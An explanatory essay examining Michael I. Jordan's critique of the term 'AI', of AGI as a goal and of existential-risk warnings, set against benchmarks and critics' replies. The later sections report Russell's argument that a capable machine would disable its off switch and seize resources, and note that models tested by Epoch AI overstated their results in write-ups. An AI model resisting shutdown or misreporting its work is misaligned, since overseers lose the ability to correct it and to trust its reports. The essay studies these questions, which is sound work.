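# Michael I. Jordan's skepticism about AGI and existential risk from AI

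## Jordan's work and his objection to the term "AI"

Michael I. Jordan (born 1956) is an American statistician and computer scientist. He is professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, and works in Paris at Inria, France's national research institute for computing. His research helped found modern machine learning, in which programs use data to improve their predictions or decisions instead of following hand-written rules. He also persistently criticizes how the technology industry describes the field. He thinks "artificial intelligence" is a bad name for it and building a human-like machine is a bad goal, and he regards warnings that such machines will destroy humanity as science fiction.

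A few terms recur in the dispute. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system that learns from vast amounts of text, basically by predicting the next word. LLMs produce language, and current ones also carry out tasks as agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary, which is one of Jordan's complaints. Superintelligence is a proposed system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future.

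### Career and standing

Jordan received his doctorate in 1985 from the University of California, San Diego. One of his advisers was the psychologist David Rumelhart, who helped develop back-propagation, which trains a neural network by passing an error signal backwards through its layers and adjusting the parameters. Jordan started out among people who hoped that networks of simple units would explain the mind. He later moved away from that hope, but in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the brain scientist Stephen Hanson, he said that he "didn't look back and say that was crap" but had come to see a larger picture.

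Jordan's research is mostly about finding structure in data. Schrepel highlights two examples in the podcast notes *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*. Mixtures of experts, which Jordan published in 1991 with Geoffrey Hinton and two others, split a task among several small learners. A separate network sets how much weight each learner gets on a given input, and each learner comes to specialise. Latent Dirichlet allocation, which Jordan published in 2003 with David Blei and Andrew Ng, finds the themes in a collection of documents without needing any labels. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, then infers from the words which topics most likely produced them.

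Blei, Ng and Zoubin Ghahramani were his doctoral students. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and now warns of existential risk from AI, worked with him as a postdoctoral researcher.

Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ranked Jordan the most influential computer scientist in the world a few months after its launch, according to EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia’s Dominant Player* (2016). *Science* magazine reported the ranking, and journalists often mistakenly credit the magazine with making it. Besides counting citations, the software considered their rate, recency and context, to distinguish papers that build on earlier work from those that only mention it in passing. Jordan had 87,266 citations, of which the software classed 1,294 as "highly influential". Such heavy use of his methods by other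 researchers is a good reason to listen to him on what machine learning is, but a weaker one on where it is going, since Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Bengio know the same field and disagree with him.

### Three aims under one name

In spring 2018 Jordan published an essay on Medium, "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", and the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished it in 2019. He argued that people who say "AI" conflate three different aims.

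Jordan uses the term "human-imitative AI" for the 1950s ambition to build a machine that thinks like a person. In *Michael I. Jordan*, his conversation with Fridman, he mentioned a program that phones a restaurant and passes for a human caller, even coughing. He respected the engineering but thought the coughs made it "a bit of a PR stunt".

Intelligence augmentation means using computers to extend what people can do. The standard example is the search engine, which augments human knowledge by organizing the Web (Pretz, 2021, *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*). Jordan's hero in this field is Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who built tools to help people think and did not try to define intelligence.

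Jordan is most interested in intelligent infrastructure, his name for networks of data, computation and physical things that support human life. His example in Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* (2018) was the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi Chuxing. Riders request a trip in one app, drivers respond in another, and the price adjusts to current conditions. No part of the system is especially clever, and a rider may say only "I need to go to the airport", but the market still matches cars to people. He imagined a similar market for dinner, in which a user in Shanghai presses a button, nearby restaurants learn a little about that person's tastes, and they bid for the customer with discounts.

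The distinction matters to Jordan because the aims involve different problems. Roads and delivery trucks are scarce. A navigation service that gives every driver the same excellent advice will cause a traffic jam on the recommended road, and a better imitation of a human adviser would not prevent it. Jordan argues that people need a way to express how much they need the road or the truck, as they do in a market. He concludes that human-imitative AI should not be the main strategy for the other two aims.

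He offered the scheme as a loose classification, telling Synced that he draws such distinctions "from time to time to help the clarity of thought". He also expected human-like systems to become better players in sophisticated markets one day. LLMs have since made the categories much harder to separate, because the same product can imitate a conversation partner, do the work of a search engine and act for a buyer or seller.

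### How machine learning became "AI"

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the term "AI" to a 1955 grant proposal in which John McCarthy and three colleagues sought funding for a summer project at Dartmouth College the following year. Jordan describes McCarthy as "almost a philosopher" who wanted to use logical formulas to put thought into a computer. The rival programme was Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which Jordan considers close to his own idea of intelligent infrastructure.

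Jordan thinks the methods that eventually worked owe more to Wiener's tradition than to McCarthy's, and back-propagation is his best evidence. After studying control systems, he concluded that Rumelhart had reinvented the chain rule of calculus and equations that control theorists, who had no interest in the brain, already had in the 1960s. Hanson, who also knew Rumelhart, replied in the conversation for AIhub that Rumelhart had come to the method from a totally different direction. Both can be right, since Jordan was talking about the mathematics and Hanson about what led Rumelhart to it.

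*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) briefly describes the separate history of the phrase "machine learning." Arthur Samuel, an AI researcher, coined it in 1959. Statisticians, control theorists and operations researchers later adopted it and brought their own methods. By the early 2000s, on Jordan's account, machine learning was already having a significant effect on businesses, and no one in those businesses was talking about AI. The older term "AI" then came back into use and became the dominant term.

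Only the beginning of this story is documented. Bender, who also dislikes the term, writes that McCarthy's group needed a name that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from Wiener. But the topics she lists from their proposal include artificial neurons and neural networks. The term "AI" therefore covered neural networks from the start, and the proposal did not separate McCarthy's logic from Wiener's cybernetics as neatly as Jordan does.

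Jordan's guesses about why the term "AI" returned have changed over time. In 2018 he pointed to hardware companies, which make money when customers run AI algorithms on huge amounts of data "whether it works or not". In 2021 he said that the big internet companies used AI as a "buzzword" and for showing off. In his 2025 paper he wrote that LLMs' fluent language, which looked like the work of a human-like entity, "triggered the return to prominence" of the phrase. That cannot be the whole explanation, because he had published his complaint about the label in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Company public relations is a plausible motive and fits the earlier date better. But Jordan offers no evidence of how any company chose its words, and Bender's history suggests that academics seeking grants found the term just as useful.

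In The Institute (2021), Jordan argues that the term "AI" leads people to believe in "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" that drives progress and competes with humans. "We don't have that," he said, "but people are talking as if we do." He also sees the vocabulary escalating. In late September 2026 he complained to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "AI wasn't enough", so people moved on to AGI and then to "superintelligence".

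Hanson exposed a weakness in this objection when he asked Jordan, who admires the protein-folding work of the AI company DeepMind, whether it still annoyed him to hear that work called AI. "YES that's not AI!" Jordan answered. He called it optimization and biological knowledge, brought together by good engineering. But every successful machine-learning system combines optimization, data and engineering. By that standard, no system that works could be called AI, and we would learn nothing about what a given system can do from Jordan's refusal to use the term.

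Jordan told a Paris audience in 2025 that the conversation would be "much more sober" if the field had stuck with "machine learning", but he had told Fridman that he didn't like that term either and that "there's no good words for any of this". He prefers to compare the field to chemical engineering. People built chemical factories before they fully understood them, some exploded, and a discipline with real principles developed alongside them. He believes a similar discipline is now forming around data and decisions, and that the word "intelligence" distracts people from it. He doesn't mind if someone calls the finished network intelligent.

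### Hype, and the winter that did not come

Jordan criticized the hype around "big data" before "AI" became the main source of hype. In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), an October 2014 interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he forecast a "big-data winter". He expected companies to overpromise, the bubble to burst, and people to say within two to five years that the whole thing had come and gone.

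His reasoning was statistical. In a database with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns. Thirty yes-or-no columns already define 2^30 different profiles, about a billion. If an analyst searches through enough of them, some will predict heart attacks perfectly in that data by chance. The same thing happens with ordinary significance tests, where anyone who tries 10,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 500 to pass. Jordan wanted every prediction to have error bars, and he expected the engineering needed to do this at scale to take decades. In the meantime, he thought, people would act on false findings, sometimes with disastrous results, and the backlash would take support away from good projects as well as bad ones.

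The interview's headline referred to the "delusions" of big data, and Jordan protested on a Berkeley laboratory's blog. He wrote that he did not feel "that Big Data is a delusion at all" and called it "a transformative topic", as quoted in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, a message to a university mailing list (Domagoj, 2014).

On the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman, Bob (2014) treated the affair as another case of a journalist getting science wrong. Gomes replied in the comments that he had taped the interview and sent Jordan the edited text, which Jordan returned with a few minor corrections. Jordan had not seen the headline, which an editor wrote, or the opening paragraph. Gomes also quoted Jordan's own post, in which Jordan conceded that the core of the article was "actually me in my own words". Jordan disowned the headline and opening, but the forecast of a winter was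 in the text he had approved, so it is fair to hold him to it.

Jordan's forecast of a winter between October 2016 and October 2019 was wrong. In 2018 he himself told Synced that AI had drawn many more students into the field, and he complained about vendors pushing ever more computation. "Big data" did go out of fashion as a slogan, but he had predicted a time when it would be "very hard to get resources to do data analysis", and money and people poured in instead.

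The statistics were sound, but bad inferences did not lead to a collapse in funding, probably because many commercial uses tolerate error so well. A false positive can be catastrophic for a patient but hardly matters to a shop deciding which book to recommend. In 2014, Jordan himself praised one such use, Amazon's book and music recommendations, as "very, very good".

Jordan has continued to criticize AI hype as spending on AI has grown. In February 2025 he opened a conference in Paris with an attack on what he called the "Silicon Valley Fever Dream". According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he described it as a plan to take humanity's knowledge for free, spend up to trillions of dollars turning it into an AGI, and so save humanity. He said it would first make a lot of money for the companies marketing it. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a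 plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. A cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had then frightened investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for an American company.

In his July 2025 paper, Jordan described the public debate about AI as a forced choice of "hype or hysteria", in which AI either brings an era of plenty or destroys or enslaves humanity. Labeling claims by how extreme they sound doesn't settle whether any of them is true. Jordan also has a stake in his alternative, well-designed markets. The paper's main example of one is the music company United Masters, and he discloses in a footnote that he sits on its board.

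His most recent forecast is narrower than the one from 2014. He told Cerf in September 2026 that most companies would rather run AI themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and that they now can, using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He is "almost certain" that businesses will realize this works, and he expects the market to follow once they do. He said the two American firms could then collapse, though "they wouldn't necessarily bring down the economy".

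This forecast is easier to believe than a general AI winter, since a technology can flourish while its early sellers go bankrupt. It is also harder to check, because this time he gave no date. The DeepSeek panic offers some support for the last part, because American exchanges lost nearly a trillion dollars in value and the economy carried on. But a fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders. When a company that borrowed to build its data centres fails, its lenders lose money too, so how reassuring Jordan's forecast is depends on how much of the boom is financed by debt and who holds that debt.

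## His case against AGI as a goal

Jordan thinks the companies trying to build AGI are aiming at the wrong thing, even if they avoid bankruptcy and succeed. He argues that nobody has clearly defined AGI, and that building it would be neither sufficient nor necessary for the systems people need, such as safe transport. He also thinks the goal rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence, because he finds intelligence in markets and cultures as much as in individual minds.

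Jordan opposes making human-imitative AI the main goal of information technology, but not the research itself. In 2019 he called the study of the brain one of science's grandest challenges and human-imitative AI "equally grand and worthy".

### An undefined goal

In his 2025 paper, Jordan described AGI as an "amped-up term" for machines that would surpass human cognitive abilities, "whatever that might mean". He had already accused technology companies of marketing a dream.

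Other academics shared the suspicion. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt as saying that the companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, offered the less cynical explanation that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies. The forecasts could therefore be biased but sincere.

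The vagueness of the term "AGI" makes predictions about it hard to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The year is nearly over, and people can still argue about whether he was right because they have no agreed test.

But the vagueness of "AGI" can be fixed by defining it, and several researchers have tried. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weighted them equally, and tested models on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both did very badly at storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are debatable, and so is the use of a theory based on tests of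 humans, but the definition is clear enough to test whether a model meets it.

Jordan also uses a loose definition when it suits him. He calls markets intelligent because they adapt, cope with shocks and work at any scale, and people who talk about AGI can fairly ask for the same latitude. His better objection, which would apply however precise the definition of AGI became, is that an engineer couldn't work out from a high score on ten abilities what to build or who would benefit from it.

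### Better drivers on the same roads

Jordan usually uses road transport to illustrate why human-like AI isn't enough. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) summarizes his view that the technology for running a whole system of self-driving vehicles would be more like air traffic control than a human brain. In his conversation with Hanson for AIhub, he said he would expect chaos if each plane decided for itself what to do.

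In his lecture slides *An Alternative View on AI*, Jordan (2023) suggested that AI's founders wanted autonomous machines because a machine tethered to a human earns no "bragging rights" for intelligence. He thought autonomy should be "a secondary goal at best".

Hanson asked him to imagine self-driving cars that negotiate by exchanging short messages, such as "You don't hit me and I won't hit you". Jordan refused to call such cars autonomous, and Hanson granted that they would be parts of a network. So this dispute is partly about what "autonomous" means and partly about how much safer roads would get if only the drivers improved, which is an empirical question.

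The driverless-taxi company Waymo comes close to running that experiment, since its cars share ordinary streets with human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If Jordan means that large safety gains must wait for a coordinated system, this figure is strong evidence against that claim.

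Waymo's freeway record supports his case more strongly. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported in the same article. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its city service continued, at more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

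The closure was only partly a coordination failure. A network that told every car about the roadworks would have prevented it, but so would a more human-like driver, since a competent human knows what a line of patrol cars means. The better evidence for Jordan is that several cars made the same mistake. Human drivers mostly make their own errors, whereas cars that run the same software can all go wrong in the same place, and the state then has to restrict the whole fleet. Better drivers can make roads much safer, but shared errors and congestion are problems of the system and would remain.

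### The artificial chemist

Jordan told Hanson about a remark he attributed to the head of DeepMind, that the company would solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. He called this "so wrong on so many levels". He said chemical engineers who thought that way would have waited for someone to solve intelligence and then let it build the factories. Actual chemical engineers built factories without an artificial chemist.

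This account of early chemical engineering is accurate, and it shows that a discipline can develop without artificial scientists. It doesn't show that a discipline develops faster that way, because early chemical engineers didn't have the option of using them.

DeepMind's best result, the protein-folding program AlphaFold, fits Jordan's view fairly well. It is a specialized tool, and DeepMind built it by working directly on a problem in biology, which is the approach he recommends. In 2021 he said that DeepMind's work on protein folding would "live on as a real contribution to human knowledge", though he added that it had not solved the entire problem. Two years later, his lecture slides presented a statistical method for combining the hundreds of thousands of protein structures that laboratories had determined by X-ray crystallography with the hundreds of millions that AlphaFold had predicted.

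General-purpose models are a harder test of his case because they now do research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) examined the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

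In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

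The artificial chemist in Jordan's analogy is now a useful assistant but still a poor inventor. He can continue to argue that engineers don't need one, but the analogy is much weaker because in it people sat idle until intelligence was solved, while today's researchers can already use an unfinished version. Both studies concern AI research, and neither tested the models on a hospital or a transport system. An assistant that speeds up the development of the next model won't necessarily speed up work on such systems, which Jordan cares about most.

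### Martians, mice and cultures

When the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished Jordan's essay in 2019, it printed eleven commentaries and his rejoinder. Jordan counted only two commentators who rejected his framing. One was Brendan McCord, a technologist who had worked on AI at the US Defense Department. McCord asked whether researchers should be guided by the brain or by something else, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine" what other intelligence there could be.

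Jordan answered with a story, which Conversable Economist quotes. Martian computer scientists look down at Earth for something intelligent to copy. They see human brains first, but each has about a hundred billion enormously complicated neurons, and the Martians can't work out the underlying algorithm. They also suspect that a brain that evolved for human problems may not suit Martian ones.

The Martians then notice that in nearly any city, almost every restaurant has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Many small participants make this happen through local decisions, each with "only a small sliver of the information", and without a central planner. The arrangement adapts, works in towns and in huge cities, and has lasted for thousands of years "with no software updates needed". The Martians conclude that it is intelligent, and they are willing to call it an entity,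 just as they would a collection of neurons.

The story answers McCord's question by describing a second kind of intelligence, but it doesn't show that this kind can replace the first. A food market can't prove a theorem or explain a diagnosis, and so far it has always relied on human brains. Jordan replies that many market decisions "do not require very much of the human", so machines could easily mimic them. That is plausible for reordering onions, but less plausible for inventing a dish.

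His 2025 paper uses mice in a maze to show that behavior that looks like a mistake in an individual can work well for a group. A mouse learns that the left branch has twice as much food as the right. It would have the best chance of eating if it always went left, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose there are 30 mice, with 20 portions of food on the left and 10 on the right. If every mouse goes left, 10 portions go to waste and 10 mice may go hungry. If each mouse goes left with probability two-thirds, about 20 go left and 10 go right, and nearly all of them eat.

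This is a good argument against judging intelligence one individual at a time, but a weaker one against building capable individuals, because a smarter mouse that knew about the other 29 would also understand why it should go right.

The second dissenter, the financial economist Andrew Lo, considered modern AI "too powerful a set of tools" to entrust to humans as they are. He wanted researchers to model human thinking, including its lapses, and build tools that improve it. Jordan found this reasonable but said it amounted to intelligence augmentation, or "stupidity mitigation". He agreed that people mistake correlation for causation, but doubted that modeling this weakness was the best way to avoid it.

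Lo's point was stronger than Jordan acknowledged. Real markets consist of people who panic and follow the crowd, and anyone who designs a market has to anticipate them. In 2025 Jordan himself named behavioral economics, combined with the behavioral data inside LLMs, as an important subject for future research.

The same paper extends his collective view to LLMs. Jordan writes that someone who talks to an LLM is implicitly interacting with the vast number of people whose words went into it. Where those people agree, the model turns their agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthen "the illusion of personhood". A culture is also a store of stories, opinions and abstractions, and he considers comparing an LLM to a culture "equally valid" to comparing it to a person. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, takes a similar view. At the February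 2025 conference in Paris, Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Society, called LLMs "cultural learners" and said they were far from AGI, according to HEC Paris.

But the comparison doesn't support that last conclusion. A culture holds far more knowledge than any of its members. If an LLM resembles a culture, we should expect it to outdo individuals in many fields at once, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

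The statistician David Donoho gave a better reason to expect a limit to what AI can do. In his commentary on Jordan's essay, he described much of machine learning as "recycled intelligence". People record the decisions they make on a task, and a machine reuses them. The machine may score slightly higher than they do because it never gets tired, but Donoho argued that it doesn't extend the range of things humans can do. His example was the spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce errors as to remove them when the writer already spells well.

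Jordan thought the phrase was "spot-on" for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with the answers attached. But he pointed to DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as an exception. It tried vast numbers of moves in simulation and kept what succeeded, so it could go beyond the human record.

Hanson gave an older example. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a backgammon program on his own play, and Hanson asked what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro then had two networks play each other for about a month, and wrote to Hanson that the program was beating him and he didn't know how.

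For Hanson this was an example of emergence, and it explains much of his impatience with Jordan. He had already answered Jordan's essay in *AI: Nope, the revolution is here*, whose full title adds that the revolution is genuine this time. In 2022 he told Hinton, in another AIhub conversation, that Jordan's "diminishing comments" about each success amounted to a self-fulfilling prophecy of failure. Hinton then described a result that also counts against the recycling view, because it shows that learning from human records is more than storing them. A network with enough parameters to memorize completely random answers still finds the structure in the data and generalizes well when the answers aren't random.

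Recent models start from human text and then improve by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. The model got the right final answer on 49, for under $3 each on average. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, followed in November 2026.

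Learning from many people's work doesn't seem to limit what a single AI system can do, at least when a problem is well defined and someone can check the answer. The weak results in Epoch AI's experiment suggest that open-ended invention is harder, but they don't show that training on human data is the reason.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Jordan combines views on what AI should be for with predictions about what it can do, and those predictions have a mixed record. In 2014 he expected gradual progress, with no single moment when a new intelligent entity would arrive. He told Gomes that technologies move "from something circumscribed to something less and less so", as speech recognition had moved from single words to whole sentences. Even with a billion dollars for language research, he would have started with a narrow domain such as questions about geography.

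Progress has been gradual, as he said, but not domain by domain. LLMs learned from text about nearly everything and improved in many fields together. Progress has also been quick. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

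In 2019 Jordan also predicted that companies would soon "trumpet that they have solved the Turing test", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted to retire the test because it "incentivizes fakery". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. The gap supports Jordan's worry about fakery, but his prediction was about companies, and university researchers ran this test.

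| Year | Jordan's claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No single moment will bring a new intelligent entity | Right so far, though progress has been fast |
| 2019 | Computers will not match human abstract reasoning about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future" | Wrong for well-defined research problems in mathematics and theoretical physics; less clear for practical work, where Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short on most Remote Labor Index projects |
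| 2019 | AI companies will soon stage a Turing-test publicity spectacle | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, but in an academic study |
| 2025 | The race to build the biggest LLM is "not feasible" | Models have kept improving; whether the spending pays off is undecided |

The 2025 claim is the hardest to assess. Jordan told the Paris audience that the race was "going to ruin us", which is partly a prediction about money. Most academics agreed with a narrower technical version. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The gains since then make that opinion look less likely to be right, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from scaling.

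In 2019 Jordan called it "unrealistic and distracting" to make putting thought into computers the major goal of information technology. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be evidence against "unrealistic". It would not settle whether the goal is distracting, which depends on what else the same people and money could have done.

Jordan often combines claims about what machines can learn about people with claims about what they should be allowed to learn. He wrote in 2019 that companies could never collect enough data to know what people really want, and added, "Nor would we want them to". In Paris he said that models can't tell him what to do, because what is in his mind depends on his situation and on other people, and that he didn't want them to know, because "I want to continue to act like a human being". Better models may prove him wrong about what machines can learn about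 him, but that wouldn't settle whether he should let them learn it.

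## His dismissal of existential risk, and the replies

Jordan also mixes prediction with preference when he talks about whether AI could destroy humanity. He thinks that it won't and that people shouldn't spend time on the question.

In 2014 Gomes asked him about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve beyond human understanding and control. Jordan said he would take off his "academic hat" and enjoy the idea as he enjoys science fiction. He considered such talk partly philosophy and partly literature, and complained that people who engage in it "don't produce algorithmic ideas". In 2019 he conceded that such speculation has some value.

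In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement published by the Center for AI Safety. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, Jordan gave an interview to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. According to the summary in CGTN's *Expert*, he dismissed the idea of smart machines killing all humans as science fiction. In *AI at Planetary Scale*, an interview on the High Signal podcast, he said he was neither a naive optimist nor a "doomer".

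He gave his fullest answer in May 2026, when Machine Learning Street Talk's interviewer asked him about warnings from Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (*Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, 2026). Jordan called them science fiction too. The warnings' effect on people in their twenties bothered him most. In his view, these people want to build things that help their families, but the field's leaders tell them the work is too dangerous or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He found this "so demoralizing".

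Jordan claims that the catastrophe is fiction, that worrying about it gives engineers nothing they can use, that safety depends on the whole system around a machine, and that the warnings distract and discourage people. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

### The argument he rejects

Russell set out the opposing case in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers build machines to achieve objectives that people specify, but people can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. A capable machine will pursue that objective anyway, and it doesn't have to be conscious or hate people to do so. It will also work out that it can't succeed if someone switches it off. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Disabling the off switch and acquiring resources would help with almost any objective, so people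 could permanently lose control of a machine more capable than they are.

Hinton adds a reason to expect such machines. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data, then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others warned that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, although nobody knew how to make those systems reliably pursue the intended goals. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

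Jordan accepts more of this than his tone suggests. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he doesn't want to be "the God figure at the top" who designs a human value function, because people's preferences depend on the moment. That is close to Russell's premise that any written objective will be incomplete. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he said to expect "lots of lying" from computers as well as people wherever one party knows things that another doesn't. In lecture slides, Jordan (2023) made autonomy a secondary goal and gave "the many attendant dangers" as a reason.

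Jordan rejects the conclusion that machines will become capable enough to take over, though he doesn't dispute that their objectives are incomplete or that they may deceive.

### Whether the danger is fiction

Jordan does offer some arguments. He told Thriving on Overload that people arrive at the idea of superintelligence by reasoning that we have figured out human intelligence, can now put it in silicon, and only need to scale it up. He more or less accepts the scaling step, but denies that we have figured out human intelligence, because psychology is "just getting going" and neuroscience is even further behind.

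This is a good reply to anyone who thinks LLMs work because they copy the brain, but Russell's argument is about what a machine can do, not how closely it resembles us. Jordan's favorite comparison, to chemical engineering, also counts against him. If chemical engineers could exploit reactions they didn't understand, AI companies may be able to build very capable machines without understanding intelligence.

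His second argument, from economics, is that people know things about their own needs and abilities that they won't reveal, so no central machine could know everything and tell us the answers. That is a strong objection to putting a superintelligence in charge of an economy, but it doesn't show that one would be safe. A machine can do enormous damage without knowing everything, just as armies and fraudsters can.

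Jordan says less about self-improvement. The idea that AI will build better AI, which then builds better AI, "just feels like a metaphor" to him. He works with improving algorithms and doesn't see them getting out of control like a virus. But the idea is more than a metaphor, because AI already does some of the work of building AI, as OpenAI's figures on its research agents show. The process may never run out of control, since people still direct that research and the models that Epoch AI tested were poor at inventing new methods.

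Jordan was most dismissive of the idea that several artificial brains could fuse and do incalculable things, which resembles Hinton's point about copies. "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it," he told Machine Learning Street Talk. Yet large networks are ordinarily trained by pooling the work of copies. Many processors each run a copy of the network on a share of the data, and the system averages the results. How far this advantage goes is a fair question, but Jordan dismisses the idea without arguing the point.

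He also gives no probability for the risk. Since 2014 he has wanted error bars on every prediction, but "science fiction" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Nobody can derive that number from past cases, and the researchers may be badly wrong. But no engineer would open a bridge that had a 5% chance of collapsing. To justify ignoring the risk, Jordan needs to explain why he thinks it is far smaller than his colleagues do, and calling it "science fiction" doesn't explain that.

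### What the worry has produced

Jordan's complaint about missing algorithms was reasonable in 2014, because philosophers and futurists were doing much of the writing about superintelligence, but it stopped being true within three years.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on human judgments instead of a written objective. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a score, r, that accounts for the choices. The model assumes that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

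e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The system then practices to raise its score. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

The paper cites Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the danger of machines with the wrong objectives. OpenAI later used the paper's approach to train ChatGPT, so an idea that came partly from the literature Jordan dismissed helped to make the best-known product in the field. A flaw of this approach is that people tend to reward answers that please them. When the host of High Signal blamed this kind of training for chatbots that never admit ignorance, Jordan agreed that they try to please.

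Russell's own proposal is even closer to Jordan's research. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, and *Human Compatible* uses a game to show why. A robot has a plan whose value to its owner could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. If it acts at once, the average result is +10. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets the owner decide, she stops the plan in the 40% of cases where its value is negative and approves it in the other 60%, where the average value is +30. The average result is then 0.6 × 30 = +18, so the robot does best by letting its owner switch it off if she chooses.

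The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about her preferences, and it shrinks if she often makes the wrong decision. A real LLM is also far more complicated than this robot. But Jordan complained to Machine Learning Street Talk that there was "no economic thinking" behind the warnings, and this is a game between two parties who know different things, a kind of problem he studies himself.

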